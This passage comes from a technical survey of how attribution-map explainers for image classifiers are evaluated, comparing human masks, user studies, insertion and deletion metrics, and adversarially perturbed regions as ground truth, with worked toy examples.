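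Passing the weight test is also much weaker evidence than failing it, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong regions. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents an interpretable image classifier, finds low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights. Adebayo and colleagues offered their tests as a way to rule methods out for particular tasks, not as a judgement on existing methods.

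### Changing the model while keeping the explainer

In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared attribution maps of chest X-rays with masks drawn by radiologists. The agreement was poor, and they concluded that such maps were not reliable enough for interpreting networks in medical imaging. Baniecki and colleagues suspected that the masks had exposed a weakness of the networks instead. To test this, they trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, on chest X-rays and then trained it further with an additional term in the loss:

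$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{x}\bigl\lVert g(f,x) - M(x)\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $g(f,x)$ is the explainer's map for network $f$ on X-ray $x$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $M(x)$ is the radiologists' mask. Lowering this loss moves the maps onto the mask. They inverted the masks for a second version of the network, which moves the maps off the original masks. All maps came from Grad-CAM. The table gives the results on separate X-rays. AUC measures how well the network ranks X-rays with the condition above those without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The hit rate is a form of the pointing game.

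| Condition | Network | AUC | Hit rate of Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | maps trained onto the mask | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | maps trained off the mask | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | maps trained onto the mask | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | maps trained off the mask | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The two retrained networks diagnose enlarged cardiomediastinum equally well, but the same explainer looks excellent on one and useless on the other.

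The additional training may have changed which parts of the X-ray the network uses, in which case Grad-CAM's maps correctly reflected the change. Or it may have changed the maps without much effect on how the network reaches its diagnosis. Heo, Joo and Moon had already shown in 2019 that one can alter a network's maps without making the network less accurate. The hit rates can't distinguish between these possibilities, which is a good reason not to use them alone to grade an explainer.

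Baniecki and colleagues go further and say that mask scores primarily evaluate the model. Their larger experiment supports the weaker claim that a mask score depends on both the model and the explainer. They combined three architectures with four explainers (Grad-CAM was not among them), trained one version of each pair onto the masks and one off them, and measured the gap in mask share between the two versions. In a regression on these gaps, replacing DenseNet with a Swin transformer, a more recent architecture, added 0.058, and replacing plain gradients with SmoothGrad added 0.038. The choice of explainer therefore had an effect comparable to that of the choice of network. The gaps were also much smaller than in the Grad-CAM example, and no pair averaged more than 0.17. In some pairs, one version became clearly worse at diagnosis, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. An evaluator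 who wants to grade the explainer therefore needs some other way to find out what the model did.

### Overlap scores under attack

Nur and Sadat changed the images instead of the network. They altered 189 ImageNet photographs with two attacks on EfficientNetV2B0, a convolutional network. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) changes the pixels in one step, while the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) takes ten smaller steps. Before and after the attacks, they kept the top 15% of pixels in each explanation and calculated the intersection over union of those pixels with a mask of the object.

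| | Accuracy | Grad-CAM | LIME | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.94% | 34.66% | 24.78% | 19.83% |
| FGSM | 58.73% | 33.67% | 24.57% | 19.63% |
| BIM | 45.50% | 32.75% | 24.63% | 19.46% |

Accuracy fell by half while the overlap hardly changed. This appears to support the charge of confirmation bias, since the network now gives wrong labels but the explanations still score as well for marking the object that people see. Nur and Sadat conclude more cautiously that this combination of explainers and metrics is not effective at detecting an attack.

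The Segment Anything Model, a neural network that outlines objects in pictures, produced the masks in this study. They stand for what people would mark, but they are not human annotations in the usual sense. Nur and Sadat then picked out by hand the images whose masks looked clean and left out any with several instances of an object, so the remaining images suit the method.

It's also unclear whether the overlap should have fallen. The attacks were untargeted, so they may have changed a label from one kind of fish to another, and the new label may well still depend on the pixels that show the fish. Nearly half the photographs kept their correct label even under BIM, and the averages don't separate these from the rest. Two quite different maps can also have the same overlap with a mask, for instance if one marks the head and the other the tail. The range of possible scores is limited too.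 If an object fills 45% of the picture, the top 15% of pixels can't reach an intersection over union above one third. The study therefore shows that overlap scores are insensitive to large changes in the network's output. It doesn't show that the explanations were wrong, which would require knowing which pixels produced the new labels.

The study's other error measure, the root mean square difference between map and mask, also barely changed. SmoothGrad ranked first on this measure but last on overlap.

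### Plausibility as a goal

One reply to the charge is that evaluators sometimes want explanations to agree with human judgement. Colin and colleagues point out that a list of all the network's parameters would be a completely faithful explanation, but nobody could use it. People also have to be able to understand an explanation, and comparing it with human judgement is a reasonable way to test whether they can, as long as the result isn't reported as faithfulness.

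Masks can also legitimately be used to test the model. If an evaluator already has good reason to trust an explainer, low overlap between its explanations and radiologists' masks is a sign that the network may be diagnosing from the wrong part of the X-ray. Baniecki and colleagues recommend using human annotations in this way. The same comparison can't also be used to grade the explainer, because it assumes the explainer is trustworthy.

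Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, goes further by training vision models to imitate human explanations as well as to give the right label. He reports that the models adopted human strategies and became more accurate. If more models were trained like this, the assumption behind mask scores would be true more often. But the X-ray experiment is a reason for caution, because a network can be trained until its maps match the masks whether or not the features it uses have changed. Showing which features it uses would take separate evidence.

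### Studies of use

A stronger reply is to keep people in the evaluation without letting them decide what a correct explanation looks like. In the prediction test by Colin and colleagues, an explanation method gets credit only if its maps help people predict the classifier's outputs. In the husky and wolf task, the classifier was wrong on half the images, so participants who relied only on recognising the animals did no better than chance.

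The study also had a control group, which received maps of visually conspicuous areas. These maps look like explanations but contain no information about the model, because they were computed without the classifier. In the last session of the husky and wolf task, the control group correctly predicted 61.4% of the outputs, and participants without maps predicted 62.9%. Participants given maps from any of the real explainers did better than both groups. This is fairly direct evidence that the test can distinguish an informative map from one that only looks like an explanation.

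Another task used leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. In the last session, participants without maps correctly predicted 78.6% of the network's outputs, compared with 86.3% for those with SmoothGrad maps. Plain gradient maps were among the best here, although they had been among the worst for huskies and wolves. Usefulness therefore depends on the task, and a single ranking of explainers would be misleading. In the ImageNet task, where no explainer helped, participants predicted whether the network would output "kit fox" or "red fox". Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed because they show which parts of an image influenced the network's output, but not which features it detected there. Knowing that the ears matter is little help if both foxes have similar ears. Fel, who also worked on this study, similarly concludes in his thesis that attribution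 maps are good enough to find simple biases but of little use in complex cases.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes. They showed 320 laypeople an image, the label from a ResNet-34 network and its confidence score, and asked whether the label was right. A third of the images had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial examples. Depending on the group, participants also saw one kind of explanation:

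| Shown in addition to label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most salient object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images of the predicted class | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that maximises the class score. On ImageNet there was no significant difference between the three kinds of map, even though one contained no information about the classifier. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial examples and weighted the other images by how often they occur in practice, all the maps helped on ImageNet, including the one made without the classifier. At least part of the benefit therefore seems to come from drawing attention to the object.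 Heat maps often marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong. On the adversarial dog photographs, seeing an explanation tended to make people agree with the wrong label. This is confirmation bias among users, and a map that always outlines the dog will encourage it.

The same study also tested whether scores against human annotations predict how useful a map is. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the pointing game, intersection over union and a related localisation score for the maps of 150 correctly classified photographs per dataset, using boxes drawn by people. They then correlated these scores with how accurate the participants had been. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, the values lay between −0.12 and 0.07. This weakens the first reply considerably. Someone who defends mask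 scores as a measure of how well explanations serve people would expect at least a moderate correlation. (The test covers only cases where the label was right, and a user can often confirm a correct label without looking at the map.)

Automatic measures of faithfulness did no better. Colin and colleagues compared usefulness with deletion, a score based on how quickly the class probability falls as the pixels a map ranks highest are removed. The relation was weak and possibly negative, and some of the least useful explainers had some of the best deletion scores. With only six explainers per task, the evidence for a negative relation is weak, but the results do show that a good deletion score doesn't guarantee a useful explanation.

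User studies still can't replace a ground truth. An unfaithful map may succeed if it leads people to a rule that happens to predict the model's outputs. The results also depend on the participants. Nguyen and colleagues found that much of what they had seen on ImageNet was reversed when they tested people on dog breeds, which most laypeople don't know well.

### Maps that win on automatic scores

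In *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024) defend human assessment by criticising objective metrics. They built an explainer, SHAPE, whose maps look like random blotches to most people but score well on deletion and insertion. Insertion, the counterpart of deletion, reveals the highest-ranked pixels first and records how quickly the class probability rises.

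SHAPE hides random parts of an image $I$ with 6,000 masks $M$. Each mask starts as a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and each cell stays visible with a probability of 0.1. A pixel $\lambda$ is important if the class probability $f$ changes a lot when the pixel is hidden. Counting the change as a drop, its score is

$$S(\lambda) = f(I) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda)=0\bigr]$$

where $I \odot M$ is the image with the mask applied. SHAPE beat Grad-CAM and a later variant, Grad-CAM++, on both metrics for all three networks in the study. On ResNet-101, for instance, it scored 0.844 on insertion (higher is better) against 0.687 for Grad-CAM, and 0.088 on deletion (lower is better) against 0.174. Against RISE, which works in a similar way, it won three of the six comparisons. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that insertion and deletion can be fooled, and that people will have to assess explanations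 until there are metrics that match human opinion.

The draw with RISE is less surprising than it may seem. RISE scores a pixel by the average class probability when the pixel is visible, $R(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda)=1]$. If every pixel is visible with probability $p$, the average over all masks is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I \odot M)\bigr] = p\,R(\lambda) + (1-p)\bigl(f(I) - S(\lambda)\bigr)$$

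The left side is the same for every pixel. Solving for $S$ gives $S(\lambda) = c + \frac{p}{1-p}R(\lambda)$, where $c$ is a constant, so the two explainers rank the pixels in the same order if they use the same masks and enough of them. The insertion and deletion metrics depend only on that order. Any difference between SHAPE and RISE must then come from settings such as the share of visible cells, or from chance in the sampling. It is hard to see how one could be a legitimate explainer while the other merely exploits the metrics.

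The standard that Chowdhury and colleagues apply is also a problem. They describe SHAPE as faithful to the model and mathematically sound, but reject its maps because the high scores contradict their "subjective expectation". They complain, for example, that important pixels lie outside the object. But a network may depend on such pixels, and ruling this out because it looks wrong is the confirmation bias that critics of human judgement warn about. The scores might still be misleading, because an explainer that works by hiding pixels has an advantage in a test that does the same.

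The case for human assessment is much stronger if it is about readability. Insertion and deletion can't distinguish a map that people can learn from from one that they can't, and an explanation that nobody understands is of little use. Prediction tests like the one by Colin and colleagues measure whether people can learn from a map without asking them whether it looks right.

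## The argument that the attacked region is the correct explanation

Three related papers get their ground truth from an experiment on the network instead of from human annotations. Göpfert and colleagues proposed this for images in 2019, Praher and colleagues for audio in 2021, and Hoedt and colleagues for both in 2022. They argue that the perturbation caused the change of label, because the clean input and its altered copy differ only in the perturbation and the network labels them differently. A correct explanation of the new label must therefore, on their argument, point to the perturbation.

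Researchers differ in how confidently they claim that the attacked region is the correct explanation. Göpfert and colleagues write that the attacked regions are "by design" the cause of the wrong label. Praher and colleagues write in their introduction that "we know exactly what in the input caused" the new prediction, but in their abstract they only call the altered parts "potentially responsible". Hoedt and colleagues recommend that evaluators use ground truth based on adversarial perturbations, because it "will no longer rely on questionable ground-truth provided by human observers", avoids the observers' confirmation bias, and allows "a more objective comparison of methods". They extend this recommendation to other deliberate modifications of a dataset. They also advise evaluators to compare several explainers every time, since LIME did much better in their image tests than in their audio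 tests.

The argument that altering the region changed the label is about as strong as a causal argument can be. The experimenter runs the same network, with fixed weights, on the image with and without the alteration, so nothing else can have changed the label. A doctor testing a drug, by contrast, has to compare patients who also differ in other ways. Two practical problems can introduce other differences between the runs. Resizing the altered image or saving it in a compressed format changes pixels outside the region, and some networks include random steps that the experimenter has to switch off. Comparing the two inputs pixel by pixel just before they enter the network, and running each several times, would reveal both problems.

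The result is also specific to the network under study, which is an advantage over human annotations. An annotator's mask around the blossoms is the same for every classifier, while a perturbation that changes Inception v3's label from "flower" to "wolf spider" may have no effect on another network. The argument is weakest in its last step, which infers that the cause of the change is the correct explanation of the new label.

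### Why the prediction changed, and why it is what it is

The questions "why did the prediction change?" and "why is this the prediction?" can have different answers. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) applies philosophical work on this difference to AI, and uses an example from the philosopher Hesslow. A barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. Oxygen and the dryness of the hay also caused the fire, but nearly all barns contain oxygen and dry hay without burning. The cigarette explains why this barn burned while others didn't, but a full account of why it burned would have to include the oxygen.

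A good explanation of a classifier's label depends on the question being asked. If someone asks why a classifier called a bird a crow, its beak and feathers are part of a good answer. They don't help explain why it said "crow" rather than "magpie", because magpies have them too. Miller distinguishes contrasts between what happened and what could have happened instead from contrasts between two cases that both occurred. An adversarial pair is the second kind, since the network did output "flower" for one image and "wolf spider" for the other. Miller adopts the philosopher Lipton's principle that the answer to a contrastive question has to cite a causal difference between the two cases. The images differ only in the perturbation, so the argument is sound for this question.

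A perturbation can itself serve as an explanation. Counterfactual explanations describe what would have had to be different for another outcome, such as a higher income for a loan to be approved, and the method that produces adversarial examples can also produce them. Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two still differ in their relation to the true label and in how far each can be from the original input.

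But an explainer in these tests isn't normally given the contrastive question. It receives the altered image and the new label, without the clean photograph. It then compares the altered image with its own substitute for missing content, such as LIME's greyed-out superpixels or the black baseline of Integrated Gradients. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls zero a reasonable "although arbitrary" choice of baseline, and notes that some explainers assume it implicitly.

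*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) shows how much an explanation depends on the baseline. It applies Integrated Gradients to a network for the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system whose states circle around two lobes. With a baseline at the centre, the explanation is roughly alike for both lobes, and another baseline produces a different explanation. Neither is wrong, because the network and the method are the same and "only the question differs".

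### A classifier with three inputs

A toy classifier makes the difference exact. Let the margin for the new class, which is its score minus the score of the old class, be

$$m = 3a + 2b - 4c$$

The classifier outputs the new label when the margin is positive. For the clean input $(a, b, c) = (1, 0.2, 1)$, the margin is $3 + 0.4 - 4 = -0.6$, so the classifier outputs the old label. If an attacker who may change only $b$ raises it to 0.6, the margin becomes $3 + 1.2 - 4 = 0.2$ and the label flips.

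| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Altered input | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Attribution with the clean input as baseline | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Attribution with a baseline of zero | 3 | 1.2 | −4 |
| Derivative of the margin | 3 | 2 | −4 |

Only $b$ changed, so with the clean input as the baseline, $b$ receives the whole rise of 0.8. With a zero baseline, $a$ contributes 3 and $b$ only 1.2. Integrated Gradients and plain occlusion both give these numbers for a linear function, and LIME does too if it hides inputs by setting them to zero. An evaluator who takes $b$ as the ground truth and asks for the single most important input would fail all three methods, although none of them is wrong. Their attributions add up to the margin of 0.2, and without $a$ that margin would have been far below zero, so the model would not have predicted the new label.

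A plain gradient map does even worse. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so its derivatives are identical before and after the attack and contain no information about where it took place. $b$ ranks last by absolute value. Deep networks aren't linear, and their gradient maps do change under attack, but the linear case isn't far-fetched, since Göpfert and colleagues describe the attack as a move along a linear approximation of the network's objective.

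The attacker could have reached the same margin by lowering $c$ from 1 to 0.8. With a zero baseline, the attribution of $c$ is then −3.2, so it still counts against the new label, but less than before. When scoring explanations, Göpfert and colleagues use only the superpixels that support the prediction according to LIME, and discard negative gradients. Such a filter could remove the attacked input from an entirely correct explanation of this attack.

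Real attacks may well work this way, by weakening the evidence for the old label. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a related problem in tests of graph networks, which classify networks of nodes and links, using an example from Faber and colleagues. A model may output one class by default and the other only when it finds a certain pattern, in which case no pattern in the input explains the default class. A singing detector might treat "no singing" as its default. If an attack kept it from detecting the voice, an explainer would have nothing to mark in support of the new label.

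The attribution also depends on which output the explainer explains. Suppose the new class's score is $3a$ and the old class's score is $4c - 2b$, which gives the same margin as before. Raising $b$ lowers the old class's score and leaves the new class's score at 3. An explainer applied only to the new class's score will correctly assign $b$ zero attribution, whatever the baseline, even though changing $b$ flipped the label. Explaining the margin, or a probability that depends on both classes' scores, avoids this problem.

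### Inputs that only work together

In the linear example, each input has its own term. If the margin is instead $4ab - 1$, with $a = 1$, an attacker who raises $b$ from 0.1 to 0.5 moves the margin from −0.6 to 1 and flips the label. The same attack would fail if $a$ were 0.5 or less, so the flip depends on $a$ even though the attacker didn't change it, just as the fire depends on the oxygen in the barn.

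Relative to a baseline of zero, the margin rises by 2, from −1 to 1, and the two inputs produce this rise jointly. Setting either input to zero removes the whole rise, so occlusion attributes 2 to each, which adds up to twice the actual rise. Integrated Gradients attributes 1 to each. With the clean input as the baseline, $b$ gets the entire rise of 1.6 and $a$ gets nothing. This correctly explains why the label changed, but it is incomplete as an explanation of why the classifier outputs the new label, because that output also depends on $a$.

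Subtracting the clean input's map from the altered input's map does not always isolate the attack. It works in the linear example with a zero baseline, leaving 0.8 for $b$ and nothing for the others. In the product example, Integrated Gradients gives each input 0.2 before the attack and 1 afterwards, so both gain 0.8, although $a$ did not change. In deep networks, maps can also change for no good reason. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises work in which small perturbations changed gradient-based maps substantially while the prediction stayed nearly the same.

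Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Classical physics can answer this because each force follows from its own law. The contributions of the variables to $3a + 2b - 4c$ can be separated in the same way, but those to $4ab$ can't. Some philosophers deny that the causes of a single event contribute by degrees, but Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) argue against this view. Attribution maps depend on there being such degrees, since they assign a number to every part of the input. So when a network has many interactions between inputs, the split between an attacked region and its surroundings depends partly on the explanation method's rule for dividing credit.

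### Perturbations with parts to spare

The perturbation counts as a single cause in this argument, but it usually consists of changes to thousands of pixels. Suppose that it has two parts, that either part alone would raise the margin from −0.6 to 0.2, and that both together raise it no further. Removing either part alone then leaves the new label in place. The ordinary test of a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it. Neither part passes this test, although the two together do. An explainer that identifies only one part has identified enough to produce the new label, but it would get half the full score against a reference containing both. An explainer that hides one part at a time would detect no effect.

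Praher and colleagues and Hoedt and colleagues both found that a few segments of a perturbation were often enough to change the label, so this problem arises in practice. It also affects tests that don't involve attacks. *GNNInterpreter* (2022), a paper on explaining graph networks, credits Faber and colleagues with identifying the pitfall of "redundant evidence", in which an explainer can look weak because it is compared with only one of several correct explanations.

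Himmelhuber et al. (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, discuss a kind of test in which the intended explanation is a house-shaped pattern of nodes. The whole house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did its square or its triangle alone. They propose searching for the most compact pattern that leads to the correct prediction and using that as the ground truth. An evaluator could similarly trim a perturbation until every remaining part is necessary, though there may be several ways to trim it, each with a different result.

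Even without redundancy, the size of a change doesn't show how much it mattered. In the linear example, suppose the attacker raises $b$ by 0.25 and lowers $c$ by 0.2. The change to $b$ is larger but adds only 0.5 to the margin, which is not enough to flip the label. The smaller change to $c$ adds 0.8, which would have flipped the label on its own. Praher and colleagues concede this point and warn that simply checking explanations against the parts with the highest magnitude could lead to false conclusions.

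*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) makes the same point about medical data. The difference between an input and its counterfactual shows where the input changed, but not which changes influenced the prediction. On almost every metric and dataset, this difference scored clearly worse as an explanation than Integrated Gradients with the counterfactual as baseline.

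### Some attribution must fall on the region

Göpfert and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. All of their explainers marked pixels outside the attacked region, and they considered this unsurprising because the network bases its prediction on the whole image. The attack only changes the predicted label, and pixels outside the region can contribute to both the old label and the new one. They hoped that better understanding how labels relate would lead to a reference in which the surrounding pixels mattered less.

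A defender of the test can accept all this and still make a weaker claim, that a correct explanation must give the attacked region some of the attribution, even if it also points to other places. This is a good reply, and the Sensitivity(a) axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues supports it. The axiom requires that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. If the attacked region counts as one feature and the clean image is the baseline, an explainer that gives the region no attribution violates the axiom.

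The guarantee depends on that baseline. Suppose the attacker lowers $c$ from 1 to 0 in the linear example and leaves $b$ at 0.2. The margin rises from −0.6 to 3.4. With a zero baseline, $c$ now equals its baseline value and gets no attribution, even though it is the only input that changed.

Using the clean image as the baseline solves this problem, but Integrated Gradients then passes the test almost automatically. Every unaltered pixel equals its baseline value and receives zero attribution, so the whole map lies inside the attacked region, even if the gradients come from a different network. Subtracting the two images finds the region just as well. With this baseline, the test can only examine how the attribution is spread within the region. Users of an explainer also rarely have a clean copy of the image to compare with.

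A logic-based version of the reply needs no baseline. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define a "why" explanation as a set of feature values, none of them superfluous, that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. A "why not" explanation is a set of features, again none of them superfluous, that can change the prediction if their values change.

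Ignatiev and colleagues give the example of a small decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. The user skips anything long, reads short items that start a new thread, and reads short follow-ups only if the author is known. Shortening a long item that starts a new thread and has a known author changes the prediction from "skip" to "read". Only the length has changed, but shortness alone doesn't guarantee "read", since the user skips short follow-ups by unknown authors. Two sets of features are each enough to guarantee it, short and new thread, or short and known author. (Ignatiev and colleagues list only the first, but the second follows from the same tree.) Each set includes the feature that changed and one that didn't.

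Ignatiev and colleagues prove that every "why" explanation shares at least one feature with every "why not" explanation of the same prediction. Restoring the attacked region of an image brings back the old label, so the region contains a "why not" explanation of the new one. Every "why" explanation of the new label must therefore include at least one attacked pixel. This also follows without the theorem. If a set of pixels outside the region guaranteed the new label, "wolf spider", the clean image would get that label too, because it has the same pixels there.

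In the linear example, if all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the only "why" explanation of the new label consists of both $a = 1$ and $b = 0.6$. The theorem applies only loosely to attribution maps, because they aren't sets of input values guaranteed to produce the label. The theorem is a reason to distrust an explainer that misses the attacked region completely, but not to require that the explainer rank the region first.

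*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows how to turn an adversarial example into an answer to a "why not" question, by taking the features that changed as the answer. But the attacks in the three papers can change every pixel in the permitted region, so the attacked region will usually contain many pixels that a minimal answer would leave out.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature belongs to some "why" explanation exactly when it belongs to some "why not" explanation. So there must also be a change involving $a$ that reverses the new label. Lowering $a$ to 0.9 does this by bringing the margin down to −0.1. An experimenter who had started from that input and attacked $a$ to get the altered copy would have named $a$ as the cause. The feature that counts as the ground truth therefore depends on which input the experimenter started from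 and which features could be attacked.

### What "objective" can mean

Hoedt and colleagues are right to call the comparison "more objective" in one respect. Anyone with the network, the image and the attack settings can reproduce the reference and run the network to confirm that the perturbation changed the label. No step depends on what people think should matter. This is a substantial improvement over a mask that nobody has checked against the network.

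People still choose the attack, the region, the target label and the score, so they can report results selectively, just as they can with masks. They also choose the question, and they cannot settle that choice by measuring the network. Such choices affect other automatic tests too. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that even for linear models, the value that replaces deleted pixels determines which explainers score best on deletion. With zero as the replacement, Integrated Gradients, RISE, occlusion and gradient times input are optimal, while uniform noise favours different methods.

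The test is therefore only as good as the match between the attack and the question the explainer is answering. The evaluator has to ask for an explanation of the new label on the altered image, and preferably of the margin over the old label. Beyond that, a few more runs of the network show how much one can reasonably demand:

- **Replace the attacked region with neutral content.** If the margin for the new label falls, the region supports that label, and a positive attribution is the right thing to expect. If the margin rises, as it would after the attack that lowered $c$ to 0.8, the region still counts against the new label, and a score that ignores negative attributions will punish correct explanations.
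- **Keep the attacked region and replace everything else.** If the new label survives many such replacements, the surroundings contribute little that the label depends on. In the linear example it doesn't survive, because setting $a$ to 0 brings back the old label.
- **Remove parts of the perturbation.** If the label stays the same without some of them, the evaluator should accept any selection that is enough to produce it, and not insist on the full region.

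An evaluator can fairly expect an explainer to rank the attacked region first if that region supports the new label and keeps the model predicting it in nearly any surroundings. If the evaluator knows only that the label changed, attribution to other regions is not evidence of a mistake, and even when the explainer gives the attacked region no attribution, the evaluator has to check the explainer's baseline before calling the result a mistake.

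## Tests that confine the attack to a known region

With a localised attack, the evaluator knows where the perturbation is before running any explainer, and can compare that region with the explanation pixel by pixel. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a region of the image, such as one segment of a photograph or the spot where a patch will go.
2. Attack the network, changing only the pixels in that region.
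3. Keep the altered image if the label changes as intended, and discard it otherwise.
4. Run the explainer on the altered image to explain the new label.
5. Measure how well the pixels that the explainer ranks highest overlap with the region.

Restricting the attack takes only a small change to the iterative procedure. Let $m$ be 1 for pixels inside the region and 0 for all others. Each step then becomes

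$$\tilde{x}_{n+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\Bigl(\tilde{x}_n - \eta\, m \cdot \mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{\tilde{x}} L(f(\tilde{x}_n), t)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

and pixels outside the region keep their original values. The restriction makes the attack weaker. In the linear model with 150,528 inputs, shifting every value by 0.01 raised the score by about 15. If the attacker may change only a tenth of the values, the rise is about 1.5, which may not be enough to change the label.

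Many attempts therefore fail, and the test covers only regions where the attack worked, which aren't spread evenly over the image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) measures how often a patch placed at each position on a 112 by 112 grid changes the label of a correctly classified photograph. The heat map has "systematic hot- and cold-spots". If the hot spots lie near the centre, an explanation map that always marks the centre will look better than it should. Evaluators can check for this with the baseline that Zhang and colleagues used for masks, which ignores the network and points at the centre.

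There is also some evidence that explaining the margin between two classes, instead of one class's score, makes a difference in practice. In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, Gu and Tresp (2019) attacked whole photographs rather than regions, using VGG16. The maps for the clean and altered images looked the same with every explainer they tried except their own variant of guided backpropagation, although the network gave the two images different labels. Their variant normalises the maps for two classes and subtracts one from the other, which explains the difference between the two class scores. On a photograph of a sheepdog, it marked the head for the correct label, and the background and parts of the body for the wrong ones. Gu and Tresp judged the similarity of the maps by eye, but they also altered the highest-ranked pixels of attacked images, and the network recovered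 more of its accuracy when they ranked the pixels with their variant's maps than with the others.

### Attacks on single segments of a photograph

Göpfert and colleagues took 112 photographs themselves, so that none could have been in the training data of Inception v3. They used an algorithm to divide each photograph into regions by colour, regardless of what the regions showed. They then attacked the ten largest regions one at a time, always targeting the label "wolf spider", and gave up on a region if the attack failed or stopped making progress. This produced 608 adversarial examples from at most 1,120 attempts.

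The same photograph can appear several times in this collection, each time with a different region attacked. An explainer that always outlines the main object will do well when the attack hits that object and badly when it hits the sky. If the ground truth were a mask of the main object, such an explainer would do well every time. One could also compare each map with both the attacked region and the other regions of the same photograph. A map that fits them all equally well contains no information about where the attack was. Göpfert and colleagues report only how the explainers compare with one another.

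They compared LIME, guided backpropagation and plain gradient maps. LIME ranks superpixels, whereas the other two rank single pixels, so they had to match the sizes of the explanations before comparing them. For each altered photograph, they took LIME's most influential superpixel, then the top two, and so on up to the top 20. At each stage, they selected as many top-ranked pixels from each of the other two maps as LIME's superpixels contained. This gave 608 × 20 = 12,160 explanations per explainer.

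They scored each explanation with the Jaccard index, the intersection over union used for masks, and with a likeness based on the Hamming distance. The Hamming distance counts the pixels that belong either to the explanation $P$ or to the attacked region $C$, but not to both. In an image with $N$ pixels, the likeness is

$$H(P, C) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Ham}(P, C)}{N}$$

Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, the attacked region has 100, and the explanation marks 100 pixels, 60 of them in the region. The Jaccard index is 60/140, or 0.43. The Hamming distance is 40 + 40 = 80, so the likeness is 1 − 80/1,000 = 0.92. A high likeness doesn't by itself show that the explanation found the region. If the explanation had missed the region entirely, the Jaccard index would be 0, but the likeness would still be 0.80, because most of the image belongs to neither set.

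For each explanation size, the explainers received a rank from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). The mean ranks were:

| Explainer | Mean rank, Jaccard index | Mean rank, Hamming-based likeness |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.06 | 2.03 |
| Gradient map | 2.58 | 2.59 |

The second column of ranks adds almost no information to the first, because when two explanations are the same size, the one with more pixels in the attacked region ranks higher on both scores. The small differences between the columns probably come from ties or slightly unequal sizes.

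If there were no ties, the mean ranks imply that LIME (1.36) came first in 64% to 82% of the comparisons and the gradient map came last in 58% to 79%. The ordering is consistent, but ranks don't show how large the differences were. Göpfert and colleagues plot the actual scores for only one altered photograph, the one with the blossoms, along with a baseline of randomly chosen pixels that scores very low. They therefore publish much less evidence for their conclusion that all three explainers find a substantial part of the attacked region than for the ranking. The 12,160 explanations are also not independent observations, since they come from 112 photographs, one network and one target label.

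Göpfert and colleagues attribute the result to semantics, meaning that LIME and guided backpropagation draw on higher-level features of the image. They find it interesting that gradient maps did worst, because the attack itself follows the gradient. But a simpler reason to expect this is that a gradient map of the altered image shows where further small changes would have the most effect, which can be anywhere, including regions the attacker wasn't allowed to touch. LIME greys out whole superpixels. If it greys out the attacked region, the perturbation disappears, and the score for "wolf spider" should fall. LIME therefore comes close to carrying out the experiment that defines the ground truth, which a gradient map doesn't do.

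### Adversarial patches and Impact Coverage

Lin, Shafiee and colleagues (2019), in *Do Explanations Reflect Decisions?*, ran a similar test with visible patches. They objected that comparing attribution maps with gaze maps relies on the assumption that networks decide as people do, and they wanted an alternative. They pasted adversarial patches of five sizes, at random positions and angles, onto 410 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 network classified correctly. They kept the images whose label changed to the attack's target. In one image the label changed from suit to cup, and in another from sweatshirt to monitor.

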